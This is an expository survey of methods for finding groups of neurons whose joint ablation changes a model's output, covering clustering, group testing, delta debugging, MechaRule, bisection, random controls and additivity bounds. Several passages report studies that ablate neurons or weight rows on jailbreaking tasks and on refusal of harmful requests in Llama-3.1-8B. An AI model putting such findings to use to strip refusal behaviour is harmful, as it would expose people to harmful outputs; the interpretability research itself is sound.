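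Even with good clusters, a researcher can overlook an important one by ranking them badly. *NEAT* (2025) uses k-means to group neurons linked to a concept in a language model, ranks each cluster by the average of its members' individual effect scores, and deactivates all the neurons in the top-ranked cluster at once. In the six-neuron network, {C, D} would have an average of zero and rank last, even if the clustering had correctly put the two together. Ranking the clusters by their joint effect would avoid this, but would require one ablation per cluster.

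Researchers can also define the groups by task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects and ablated them together. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The groups are specialized, but they were selected using estimates of each neuron's individual effect, so the method would probably miss a dormant backup neuron.

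### Neurons that matter on the same texts

Shilov and colleagues found the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by grouping neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. They did not specify any tasks in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. On each of about ten million prompts, score every MLP neuron at the last position by |*h* × ∂log *p*/∂*h*|, where *h* is its activation and *p* is the probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
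2. Count the prompts on which each pair of neurons appears in these lists, and compute a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. Link pairs with a z-score of at least 8.
3. Divide the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of strongly linked neurons, and keep those with up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities by ablation on ten million new prompts.

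The z-score prevents neurons from being linked merely because both appear often. If two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, they would appear together on about 1,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. They would need to share about 1,250 prompts to be linked.

For the third step, Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest total of

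(z-score − γ)

over all pairs in the same community. Pairs without a link count as having a z-score of zero. The resolution γ controls the size of the communities, and a higher value gives smaller ones. This is a weighted version of the problem that Bansal and colleagues define, where pairs above γ are similar and pairs below it are dissimilar. Leiden finds good divisions quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one.

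Each division puts a neuron in only one community, even if the neuron works with several groups. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm at six resolutions and pooled the results.

On each prompt, a community had to pass the same three tests as the "an" neurons, using either all or some of its layers. Removing its neurons had to raise the KL divergence to at least 0.7. Removing only the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the divergence at 0.2 or less, and removing the community as well had to raise it to at least 0.7.

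On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer. This fell to 8.7% when a community had to pass across at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. A community that passes accounts for what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute, not for the whole prediction.

Some groups would pass by luck, so Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, in a smaller run with a million prompts. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, and the real ones 9.9%. Choosing neurons by activation alone, without the gradient, gave communities that covered only 2.5% to 2.7%. This is evidence against grouping neurons by activation, although Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that were highly active on the same prompts, while Dalvi and colleagues used correlations.

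The subset tests on the six "an" neurons show that a community can contain more neurons than it needs. With all six removed, along with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the divergence was 4.56. Restoring only the neuron in layer 14 lowered it to 0.68, and restoring the one in layer 5 as well lowered it to 0.07, almost as low as with all six. But layer 14's neuron is replaceable too, because restoring only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 lowered the divergence to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

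Their method can find such neurons even though removing any one of them has almost no effect, because a neuron only has to score higher than most others in its layer. But if a dormant backup like D has zero activation, its score is zero however large the gradient is, so it never enters the graph.

The scores also miss some neurons that are active. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that take part in addition. When Shilov and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by their average score on addition prompts, the top 40 included only 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15. They warn that a behaviour may depend on a small group of neurons even if their method doesn't find one, for example because too few prompts involve that behaviour.

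## Testing large groups and splitting them

Clustering uses the neurons' activations to decide which ones to ablate together. Adaptive group testing can start from any large group, even a whole layer, because each result determines what to test next. If ablating the group does no damage, the researcher discards all of it. Otherwise, the researcher splits it and tests the parts.

The idea comes from medicine. In the 1940s, the United States had to screen large numbers of army conscripts for syphilis, as Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) recount in *Group Testing*. The economist Robert Dorfman pointed out in 1943 that one could mix blood samples from many soldiers and test the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, while a positive one means that at least one soldier has the disease.

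### The cost of halving

Suppose exactly one of *n* neurons matters, and removing any group containing it does damage. The researcher removes half of the neurons. If this does damage, the important neuron is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about log₂ *n* tests are enough, or 14 for BERT-base.

If several neurons matter and their number is unknown, the researcher can find them one by one:

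1. Ablate all the remaining candidates together, and stop if nothing happens.
2. Otherwise, find one important neuron by halving.
3. Take that neuron off the list of candidates and return to step 1.

Each of the *d* important neurons takes one test in step 1 and at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ in step 2, where the brackets mean rounding up. One last test confirms that none is left. The total is at most *d*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + *d* + 1, the bound given in *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021). Finding ten important neurons in BERT-base would take at most 151 tests. No method that relies on yes-or-no results could do much better. Any such method needs at least 112 tests in the worst case, because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible groups of ten and no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

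The saving depends on important neurons being rare. If 984 of BERT-base's neurons matter, the bound rises to 14,761 tests, which is more than it would take to ablate each neuron individually.

Halving also requires every group that contains an important neuron to show an effect. This holds if removing any important neuron alone does damage and removing more neurons with it never hides that damage. The second condition is the monotone condition from the guarantee for greedy search. If removing each unimportant neuron does a little damage, large groups of them may also test positive, and the search wastes tests on them.

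### When a split separates the backup pair

In the six-neuron network, removing all six neurons does 16 damage, but removing only {A, B, C} does 4 and removing only {D, E, F} does 2. The other 10 comes from removing C and D together, and the split puts them in different halves. Enlarging a group never reduces the damage in this network, so the search fails only because removing C or D alone does no damage.

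If the search discards every group with an effect below 4, it drops {D, E, F}, splits the other half and returns A. With a cutoff of 5, it drops both halves and returns nothing.

A split that keeps C and D together only delays the problem. Removing {C, D, E} does 12 damage, and splitting that group can give {C, D}, whose removal does 10. But if the search continues down to single neurons, removing C or D alone does nothing. A researcher should therefore record any group that has the required effect when neither of its parts does. In a large pool, each random split has about an even chance of separating the pair, so the search will usually reach such a group while it still contains thousands of neurons.

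Programmers have a similar problem when a program crashes only if two parts of its input occur together. Delta debugging, described in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, tests each part of the input alone and also tests what remains when that part is left out. If none of these tests reproduces the crash, it splits the input more finely.

Suppose we want a group of neurons whose removal has an effect of at least 10. Neither half of the six-neuron network reaches 10, so the method might divide the pool into {A}, {B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. None of these reaches 10 either, but the pool without A has an effect of 15, so the method drops A. {B, C, D} still has an effect of 13, so the method drops E and F too. It can then drop B, which leaves {C, D}, but dropping either C or D would bring the effect below 10.

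Delta debugging stops at a group that no longer has the required effect if any one member is left out. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists the method's assumptions, which include monotonicity and a single cause. If an effect of 4 is enough, the six-neuron network violates the single-cause assumption, because {A}, {B, E} and {C, D} all qualify. Delta debugging then goes from {A, B, C} to {A} and never finds either pair.

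### Restoring groups instead of removing them

If only one combination of neurons causes the effect, ordinary group testing can find it. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025) proves this. The researcher ablates every neuron except those in the group being tested. The effect disappears exactly when that group contains at least one member of the combination, so each member plays the role of an infected soldier. In the six-neuron network, with a required effect of 10, ablating everything except {A, B} causes 12 damage, but also keeping C reduces the damage to 2, which is below the threshold. Finding a single backup pair in BERT-base would take at most 31 tests.

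*A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) describes the version with several hidden combinations as complex group testing. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that finds up to *s* combinations of at most ℓ items each, among *n* items, in about *s*ℓ log₂ *n* tests. Finding ten backup pairs in BERT-base would take about 266 tests. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the number of tests grows with *s*, and a network can have an enormous number of damaging combinations. In the party network, for example, removing the brakes of any set of guests with enough acquaintances among them changes the output.

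These tests also ablate most of the pool, which can leave too little of the network working. Backward elimination has the same problem.

The methods also assume that adding neurons to a damaging group can't cancel its effect. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) allows for items that hide a positive result, and proposes using such tests to classify neurons in the brain. In a language model, the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe could hide a positive result this way, because removing one offsets some of the damage from removing others. In the simulated walking fly, Mahdavi and colleagues retested successful removals together instead of assuming that they would combine safely. Their splitting search still needed only 66 to 97 tests.

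### MechaRule

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) applied adaptive group testing to language models in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their method, MechaRule, looks for single neurons that can change a model's behaviour, then for readable rules that predict when they do. A rule might be based on whether the first number in a sum is divisible by 3.

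The neurons are coordinates of the MLP blocks' output vectors. Sovrano and colleagues ablate them by replacing their values with averages while the model writes its answer, and measure the flip rate, the share of prompts where the outcome changes. They measure it separately for prompts where the model originally succeeded and prompts where it failed. Within each set, they separate prompts that match a rule from those that don't, and use the higher of the two flip rates. A neuron is an agonist if ablating it alone gives a flip rate of at least 20%.

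The search depends on an effect called overtopping, where a few strong neurons remain detectable inside a large group and account for most of its effect. For example, removing 475 neurons from an early layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct reduced accuracy to 1% or less on arithmetic prompts that the model had answered correctly. Removing 238 of these neurons had the same effect. Removing just one of the 238 reduced accuracy to 3% or less, while removing the other 237 left it above 80%.

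Sovrano and colleagues search each layer separately:

1. Ablate a group on up to 64 prompts of each kind and count the flips.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest flip rate that is still plausible given the count.
3. Discard the group if the bound is below 20%. Otherwise, split it in two and test both parts, continuing down to single neurons.

With 64 prompts, the search keeps a group that has at least seven flips, a measured flip rate of only 11%. This protects against discarding a group because of an unlucky sample, but some of the neurons the search returns may have a true flip rate below 20%.

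Sovrano and colleagues prove that the search is unlikely to discard an agonist if every group containing an agonist has a flip rate of at least 20% and the confidence bounds allow for the number of groups tested. They left out this allowance in their experiments because it made the bounds too loose to rule out many groups, so the proof does not cover the reported runs.

The researchers tested MechaRule on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and GPT-J-6B. The tasks were arithmetic with numbers up to 299 and jailbreaking, in which a prompt succeeds if it gets the model to give a harmful answer. To measure what the search missed, they also ablated every candidate neuron individually in five of the six model-task combinations.

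| Flip rate of the neuron alone | Agonists found by testing every neuron | Recovered by MechaRule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 791 | 447 (57%) |
| 30% to 50% | 274 | 215 (78%) |
| 50% or more | 133 | 129 (97%) |
| All | 1,198 | 791 (66%) |

MechaRule used 2.14% as many ablations as testing every neuron. It found nearly all the strongest agonists but missed a third of all agonists, and it did far worse in one direction than in the other. The next table gives the number of agonists recovered and the number of ablations as a share of those required to test every neuron.

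| Task and model | Turning success into failure | Turning failure into success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 (1.96%) | 11 of 168 (1.46%) |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 (2.63%) | 3 of 23 (0.42%) |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J | 298 of 398 (4.06%) | 10 of 16 (0.41%) |
| Jailbreaking, Qwen2-7B | 120 of 140 (2.81%) | 0 of 8 (0.04%) |
| Jailbreaking, Qwen2-1.5B | 190 of 236 (10.27%) | 1 of 11 (0.14%) |

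Overall, the search recovered 79% of the agonists that turn success into failure, but only 11% of those that turn failure into success. Sovrano and colleagues found that large groups often had weak effects in the second direction, even when they contained a neuron that had a clear effect alone. This is probably because removing one neuron can correct a wrong sum, but removing hundreds of others with it disrupts the calculation, so the answer stays wrong. The search used very little computation in this column partly because it wrongly discarded large groups early and had little left to test.

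The neurons that MechaRule found could together account for 97.6% to 100% of the models' successes, depending on the model and task. A success counts toward this figure if removing at least one of those neurons by itself would undo it, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of removing them all at once.

MechaRule uses group ablations to find neurons that leave-one-out would also find, but with far fewer tests. It isn't designed to find backup pairs like C and D, which don't count as agonists. It has an advantage over gradient estimates, which can rank neurons very differently. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 neurons with the highest gradient scores were in layer 27, and none were in layers 3 or 4. Of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects in MechaRule's ablations, 42 were in layers 3 and 4.

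### When removing more restores the answer

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) directly tested whether enlarging a group can hide its effect. He ranked MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of an attention head) by how much they contribute to the logit of the predicted word, then looked for the smallest *k* such that removing the top *k* changes the prediction.

Bisection finds *k* with few tests by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It returns the smallest *k* that changes the prediction if every larger removal also changes it. Suppose that removing the top six components changes the prediction, removing the top seven to ten does not, and removing eleven or more changes it again. If the range goes up to 16, bisection first tests removing eight, which does not change the prediction. It then considers only larger values and returns eleven.

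Oskin compared bisection with testing every value of *k* in four models. Two were his own versions of GPT-2 small, one with the usual GELU activation and one with a sigmoid.

| Model | Predictions that some removal changes | Larger removals never restore the prediction | Bisection finds the smallest *k* | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, GELU | 25 of 39 | 72% | 84% | 4 |
| Own model, sigmoid | 37 of 38 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
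| GPT-2 small | 31 of 33 | 84% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29 of 32 | 83% | 90% | 25 |

A larger removal restored the prediction in 11% to 28% of cases, depending on the model. Bisection often got the right answer anyway, because it happened not to test the misleading values. It gave the wrong answer in about nine of the 122 cases, which is too few to measure the rates precisely. The worst error was 25 components. Oskin warns that such errors don't show up in a median, so a table of typical group sizes can look right when some individual results are wrong.

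He attributes the reversals to components that share inputs and to self-repair. Removing the top *k* components changes what the others compute, so a ranking made in the intact model no longer applies to those that remain. In his GELU model, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the predicted word's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

These reversals are a problem for MechaRule's assumption too, but Oskin recorded whether a single prediction changed, while MechaRule uses flip rates over many prompts. If adding neurons to a group restores the answer on only a few prompts, the flip rate barely falls. MechaRule's poor results in the second direction suggest that averaging over prompts doesn't help when the larger group hides the effect on most of them.

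Keeping components instead of removing them can also produce reversals. Oskin kept groups of increasing size in Llama-3.2-1B and ablated everything else at the position of the prediction. Groups of about 154 and 282 components each preserved 12% of predictions, groups of 588 preserved none, and groups of 1,724 preserved 38%. A search that assumes all smaller groups will fail after one failure would have missed the smaller groups that preserved some predictions.

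For removals, Oskin tests *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the prediction changes, instead of using bisection. This is practical because the groups are small. In his GELU model, the median group had 13 components, so a typical scan takes 13 ablations.

The group that bisection returns is still useful for some purposes, because removing it changes the prediction, while removing all but its last member does not. Adolfi and colleagues' halving search finds the same kind of breaking point for sufficient groups.

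Even the full scan finds only the smallest group taken from the top of the ranking. In the six-neuron network, with a required effect of 10 and the ranking A, B, E, C, D, F, it has to remove the first five neurons, although removing only C and D would have been enough.

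## How search errors change what is concluded

Like Oskin's scan, every approach can miss groups that matter, and the groups it misses depend on the structure it relies on. The table compares the approaches for a group of ten neurons in a network the size of BERT-base, except where it lists a different pool of neurons.

| Approach | Ablations per input | What it relies on | What it can miss | Test against a known answer |
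|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every subset | 4,096 for a pool of twelve | A small pool that contains the whole group | Any group with a member outside the pool | Exact within the pool |
| Leave-one-out | 9,984 | Effects that nearly add up | Backup pairs | None for groups of neurons |
| Greedy search | 99,795 | Each member does extra damage when added | Groups that do nothing until several members are gone | Right in 21 of 21 artificial ten-neuron systems |
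| Beam search, width 5 | Up to 459,000 | Partial groups that do enough damage to stay in the beam | Mostly the same groups as greedy search | Right in 10 of the same 21 systems |
| Gradient descent on gates | One forward and one backward pass per training step | Slopes that lead from the starting gates to the group | Backup pairs, if the gates start near zero | Optimal for 32.7% of short sentences |
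| Clustering | 1,488, one per cluster | Neurons with the same job behave alike | Dormant backups | None |
| Splitting large groups | Up to 151 | Large groups show the effects of their members | Backup pairs that a split separates | Found 66% of the neurons that matter alone |

The tests in the last column are not comparable. Mahdavi and colleagues used the artificial systems to look for the smallest group that can still do a task, and backup pairs cause little trouble for greedy search when that is the goal. De Cao and colleagues removed words from the short sentences, not neurons from the model. Sovrano and colleagues tested splitting, but they were looking for single neurons. None of these studies measured how far a search fell short of the most damaging group of neurons in a language model.

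### Equal budgets and known answers

The closest thing to such a measurement concerns a model's inputs rather than its neurons. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared ways of choosing the tokens (words or parts of words) that a text classifier relies on. They let each search method run the classifier about 1,000 times, so no method could do better simply by testing more groups of tokens.

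One of their scores is the fall in the classifier's confidence when the chosen tokens are missing, which is the group effect with tokens in place of neurons. For 500 short sentences from film reviews, they also tested every allowed group to find the best possible score. The table shows some of the results from the paper's supplement, in percentage points.

| Method | How it chooses tokens | Fall in confidence | Search error |
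|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Tests every allowed group | 56.29 | 0 |
| Parallel local search | Improves ten random groups by swapping tokens | 56.28 | 0.01 |
| Ordered search | Tests the groups that LIME's scores favour | 56.24 | 0.05 |
| Random search | Tests random groups and keeps the best | 56.11 | 0.18 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to random removals, much like COAR | 52.42 | 3.87 |
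| Taylor search | Runs a beam search guided by gradients | 45.65 | 10.64 |

Random search did better than LIME and much better than the beam search. The length of the sentences, which averaged about 11 tokens, helps explain this. Eleven tokens form at most 462 groups of any one size, so 1,000 random tests can cover most of them.

On longer texts, only parallel local search consistently beat random search. Local search repeatedly swaps a token in the group for one outside it and keeps the swap if the score improves. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with documents about 25 times as long as those sentences, local search was still improving when its budget ran out, while random search had levelled off. So a search that has stopped improving may still be well short of the best group.

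Even an exhaustive search can't correct a misleading score. Classifiers don't normally train on texts with missing tokens, so their confidence may fall partly because the input is unusual. Hase and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on such texts as well. Removing the best groups lowered confidence by 49.26 points in these classifiers, compared with 56.29 in the original ones. Search error was zero in both cases, so it can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may be measurement error, but the two sets may also have learned to rely on different tokens.

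### Finding nothing

Removing the best group always does at least as much damage as removing the group a search returns, so the search gives only a lower bound on the largest effect. To conclude that no small group matters, a researcher needs an upper bound, which an ordinary search doesn't provide. In the six-neuron network, for example, a greedy search that returns {A, E} does not rule out a pair with an effect of 10.

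*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 on the task of choosing between two names. Chen and colleagues removed connections between components instead of removing neurons. Three of these connections form a path from the input, through the first MLP block and one attention head, to the output. The model still answered at least 99.8% of the prompts correctly with any one of the three removed, but only about 31% with any two removed. A leave-one-out search would therefore have scored all three close to zero. Chen and colleagues found them by comparing the results of many searches and then exhaustively testing combinations of the 11 connections common to those results.

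These connections may not back each other up. As with the probabilities of "Scar" and "Simba", additive changes in logits can look like an interaction, because accuracy changes only once the wrong name's logit exceeds the right one's. The accuracy of 31% is also below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model now chooses the wrong name more often than the right one. The zeros that replaced the connections may have sent a false signal to the later layers.

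*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that ablating a selected group of MLP neurons left accuracy unchanged on the same kind of task, choosing between names. The study scored MLP neurons with gradient-based methods on 1,000 prompts per task, took the top 10% for each prompt, and kept the neurons that appeared on at least half of the prompts. MLP neurons may matter little for this task, since its best-known components are attention heads. But this selection would also have missed dormant backups, because they score too low, and neurons that matter on fewer than half of the prompts. The result therefore applies only to the selected neurons, not to MLP neurons in general.

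An exhaustive search can support a null result, but only for the pool of neurons it searched. For 4 of the 32 two-step questions that Yavuz studied, patching all twelve neurons in the pool did not flip the answer, and neither did patching any smaller subset. Those pools therefore contain no group that flips the answer, but other neurons in the same models could still form one.

Measurement error can also produce a false null result. Mean ablation alone would have made Yavuz's capital-city neurons look unimportant. A better search wouldn't have changed that, because the search had already found them.

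### Showing that a group matters

If removing a group causes clear damage, missing a more damaging group doesn't make that result wrong. Search error is therefore a smaller threat here, and the evidence depends mainly on the controls.

One necessary control is a random group of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* draws it from the units that the search did not select, with the same mix of component types, and computes

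necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the selected group) / original accuracy.

Without this comparison, a large group can seem important merely because removing it takes out many neurons. The test should also use new prompts, because a search that tries many groups will favour those that happened to score well on the prompts it used.

A group can pass this test without mattering to one task in particular. The study compared six tasks in five language models, using both neurons and larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). With the larger components, ablating a task's own group lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the groups for other tasks. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. These figures are from one of the two scoring methods, and the other showed the same contrast.

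The neuron groups were specific to their tasks, but they described individual prompts poorly. The neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. So a group of neurons can matter for a task while leaving out most of the neurons that score highly on any one prompt.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used a stricter random control. They looked for rows of a model's weight matrices whose removal would make the model refuse harmful requests. Each row computes one coordinate of its matrix's output, so zeroing the row and its bias is the same as zero-ablating that coordinate on every input. They compared each group of rows with three random groups that matched its number of rows in each layer.

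The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused.

| Prompts about | Rows removed | Selected rows | Random rows, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Medical topics | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |

The random groups came from the same layers, so the difference must depend on which rows were removed within each layer. But the medical result is less useful than its large gap suggests, because removing that many rows also reduced the model's accuracy on school maths problems to zero. The selected rows therefore matter for much more than refusal.

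Random groups don't protect against measurement error either. Yavuz's capital-city group passed such a test, although its effect came from a nearly constant signal.

### The smallest group, or the only one

A successful search gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest group. If it finds four neurons that change an answer when removed together, the smallest such group has at most four members. To show that it has exactly four, a researcher must rule out every smaller group. In BERT-base, testing every group of three would alone take years.

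Checking that a group is minimal, meaning that no member can be dropped, is much quicker than checking that it is the smallest. But a minimal group need not be the smallest, even when contributions add up. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an example from models that sum separate functions of their input features. Two sets of features with different sizes each guarantee the same decision, and removing any feature from either set breaks its guarantee. Certified methods, such as Hadad and colleagues' use of blocking sets, can sometimes prove that no smaller solution exists, but so far only in small networks.

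It is easier to disprove that a circuit is unique than to prove it, because one alternative is enough. Chen and colleagues ran a gradient search for a circuit that could do the names task with all other connections zeroed. To look for an alternative, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both answered every prompt correctly.

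The circuits from twenty runs with this penalty shared 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit. Without the penalty, the circuits from twenty runs with different random starts shared 20 of 6,560. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't have a single privileged circuit.

These counts exaggerate how differently the circuits function. The 11 common connections alone were enough for more than 90% accuracy. With the three connections described earlier ruled out, the search could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well. It succeeded when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names in the sentence.

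The circuits also don't seem to be independent backups. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 removed connections were essential, or other connections left in place disrupted the circuit. Each circuit can do the task alone, but that is weak evidence that the intact model uses them as two separate mechanisms.

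*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also finds that repeated searches return different connections, but it draws a more cautious conclusion. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". Circuits found with common words looked different from those found with rare words, but their connections were useful for both kinds of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

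The researchers also tested whether their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Their method detected the difference. This result makes it less likely that they missed separate mechanisms in the copying task, although they did not test for differences inside individual components.

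Neuron searches differ in a similar way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the groups that two scoring methods chose for the same task had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Two groups of equal size with that overlap would share about 28% of their members. Eswar and colleagues found that two scoring methods could each make a model refuse harmful requests, even though their highest-ranked rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. They say they didn't test whether the rows were necessary or the only ones that would work.

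Alternative groups may share neurons. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz checked four groups of four neurons that each made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". All four contained the same two neurons. Readers would miss the alternatives if only one group were reported, and they would not learn about the two shared neurons if told only that the groups differ.

### Comparing types of neurons

Researchers often ask whether one type of neuron, such as those that respond strongly to one kind of image, matters more than another. The answer can depend on which neurons of each type they sample. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this in four image classifiers.

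For each class of image, they divided the units in every layer into four equal groups by selectivity, meaning how much more a unit responds to that class than to others. They then divided each group into four by average activation, giving 16 equal groups. They zeroed one group at a time and measured how many places the correct class fell in the classifier's ranking.

In all four classifiers, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet, the classifier studied in most detail, removing this group from one layer lowered the class "bookcase" by almost 300 places. Removing selective units with lower activations usually had little effect. A study that samples selective units without considering activation would therefore average a few large effects with many small ones, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

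The units whose activations best identify a class are not always the ones the network uses to recognize it. Hayne and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the class from each group's activations. The classifiers worked best with highly selective groups, including units that respond less to the target class than to others, but removing many of those groups had little effect on the original network.

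Some of the apparent importance of active units may be measurement error, because zero ablation also removes a unit's constant signal. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help check this. There could also be search error, because Hayne and colleagues removed each of the 16 groups separately, which would miss backup pairs split between two groups.

Eswar and colleagues show that a stable ranking can also be wrong. They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B with several scores, first using 8 texts and then 128, and measured how well each score's two rankings agreed. They then removed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores, which should do little damage if the score correctly identifies unimportant rows. They measured damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

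| Score | Agreement between rankings | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size and input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP (traces the output back through the layers) | 0.913 | 830.4 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows that Wanda or average activation ranked as least important raised the model's perplexity above that level. The most stable rankings were therefore among the least useful, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B.

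Eswar and colleagues zeroed groups of the same size in the same way, so the differences come from which rows each score selected. The absolute damage is harder to interpret, because zeroing 30% of a model's rows puts it in a very unusual state. The rankings also pool rows from every layer and every kind of weight matrix, so a score based on activation may rank many rows last simply because their matrices produce small outputs. Hayne and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing units only within the same layer.

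### When effects nearly add up

There is a good argument that search error is often small in practice. Suppose that the effect of every group of *k* neurons is within ε of the sum of its members' single effects. Let T be the group that sorting returns and S* the best group of the same size. T has the largest sum of single effects, so

Δ(T) ≥ sum(T) − ε ≥ sum(S*) − ε ≥ Δ(S*) − 2ε.

The search error is therefore at most 2ε. If ε is 5% of the best group's effect, the group found by sorting has at least 90% of that effect, so a more complicated search could add at most the remaining 10%.

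Some evidence suggests that the effects of removing MLP neurons are nearly additive, as they were in Yavuz's pools of twelve. *Perturbation Probing* reports tests of 105 pairs of neurons in four models. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of removing a pair differed from the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone by an average of 2.2%. Neurons in the same layer compute their activations independently from the same input, so removing one can't change another's activation, although later layers can still combine their effects.

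But the bound requires every group to be nearly additive, while these studies measured averages over selected groups. In the six-neuron network, only two of the 15 pairs interact, yet one of them is the best pair. The 2.2% also applies only to neurons with measurable individual effects, and *Perturbation Probing* acknowledges that the test can't rule out interactions among the others.

Even a random sample could miss many backup pairs. If 105 randomly chosen pairs showed no strong interaction, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all pairs interact strongly. In BERT-base, 3% would still be about 1.5 million pairs.

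Larger components give clear examples of interactions. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, the separate effects of three groups of attention heads did not reliably predict what happened when heads from several groups were removed together. Adding a term for each pair of groups reduced the average prediction error from 0.386 to 0.236. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tests how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the last two digits should be greater than 32. One early MLP block partly compensated for the loss of two others. The result was similar with mean and resample ablation, so it did not depend on one choice of replacement value.

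A whole MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so interactions between blocks don't show that single neurons interact as strongly. If a researcher wants a group of neurons that can change a behaviour, sorting may well be good enough. Near-additivity in a sample is much weaker evidence that no other group matters, because a single exception could make that claim false.

### Checking a search

The checks below all use the same group effect, so none of them can reveal measurement error, which a researcher should test for first.

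A researcher can then set the returned group aside and remove random subsets of the remaining neurons. If one of these subsets does more damage than a returned group of the same size, the search has missed a better group. If 1,000 random subsets all do little damage, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of subsets of that size do much damage. This extends the test that Kramár and colleagues use for single effects, but it can easily miss a rare group. In BERT-base, a random subset of ten neurons has about one chance in 1.1 million of containing a given backup pair. A subset of 1,000 has about a 1% chance, but testing subsets that large is useful only if the network still works with a tenth of its neurons missing.

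Removing random subsets together with the returned group is also worthwhile. If the search has found C but not D, tests that leave C in place won't show that D matters.

Swapping members tests whether a small change improves the group. For ten neurons in BERT-base, trying every exchange of one member for one outsider takes 99,740 ablations, about as many as the original greedy search. An exchange that does more damage shows that the first group was not the best, but finding none doesn't rule out a better group that differs by two or more members. In the six-neuron network, no single exchange improves {A, E}, but replacing both with C and D raises the effect from 6 to 10. Trying every exchange of two members in BERT-base would take about 2.2 billion ablations, or 26 days on one input.

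Restarting the search helps if the result depends on a random choice, such as the initial gates. As with a wider beam, a run that finds a better group shows that the earlier result was not the best. If two groups have equal effects, they may be genuine alternatives. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about whether a group is the best. If each run has a 5% chance of finding the best group, twenty runs will all miss it 36% of the time, and they may still agree on another group.

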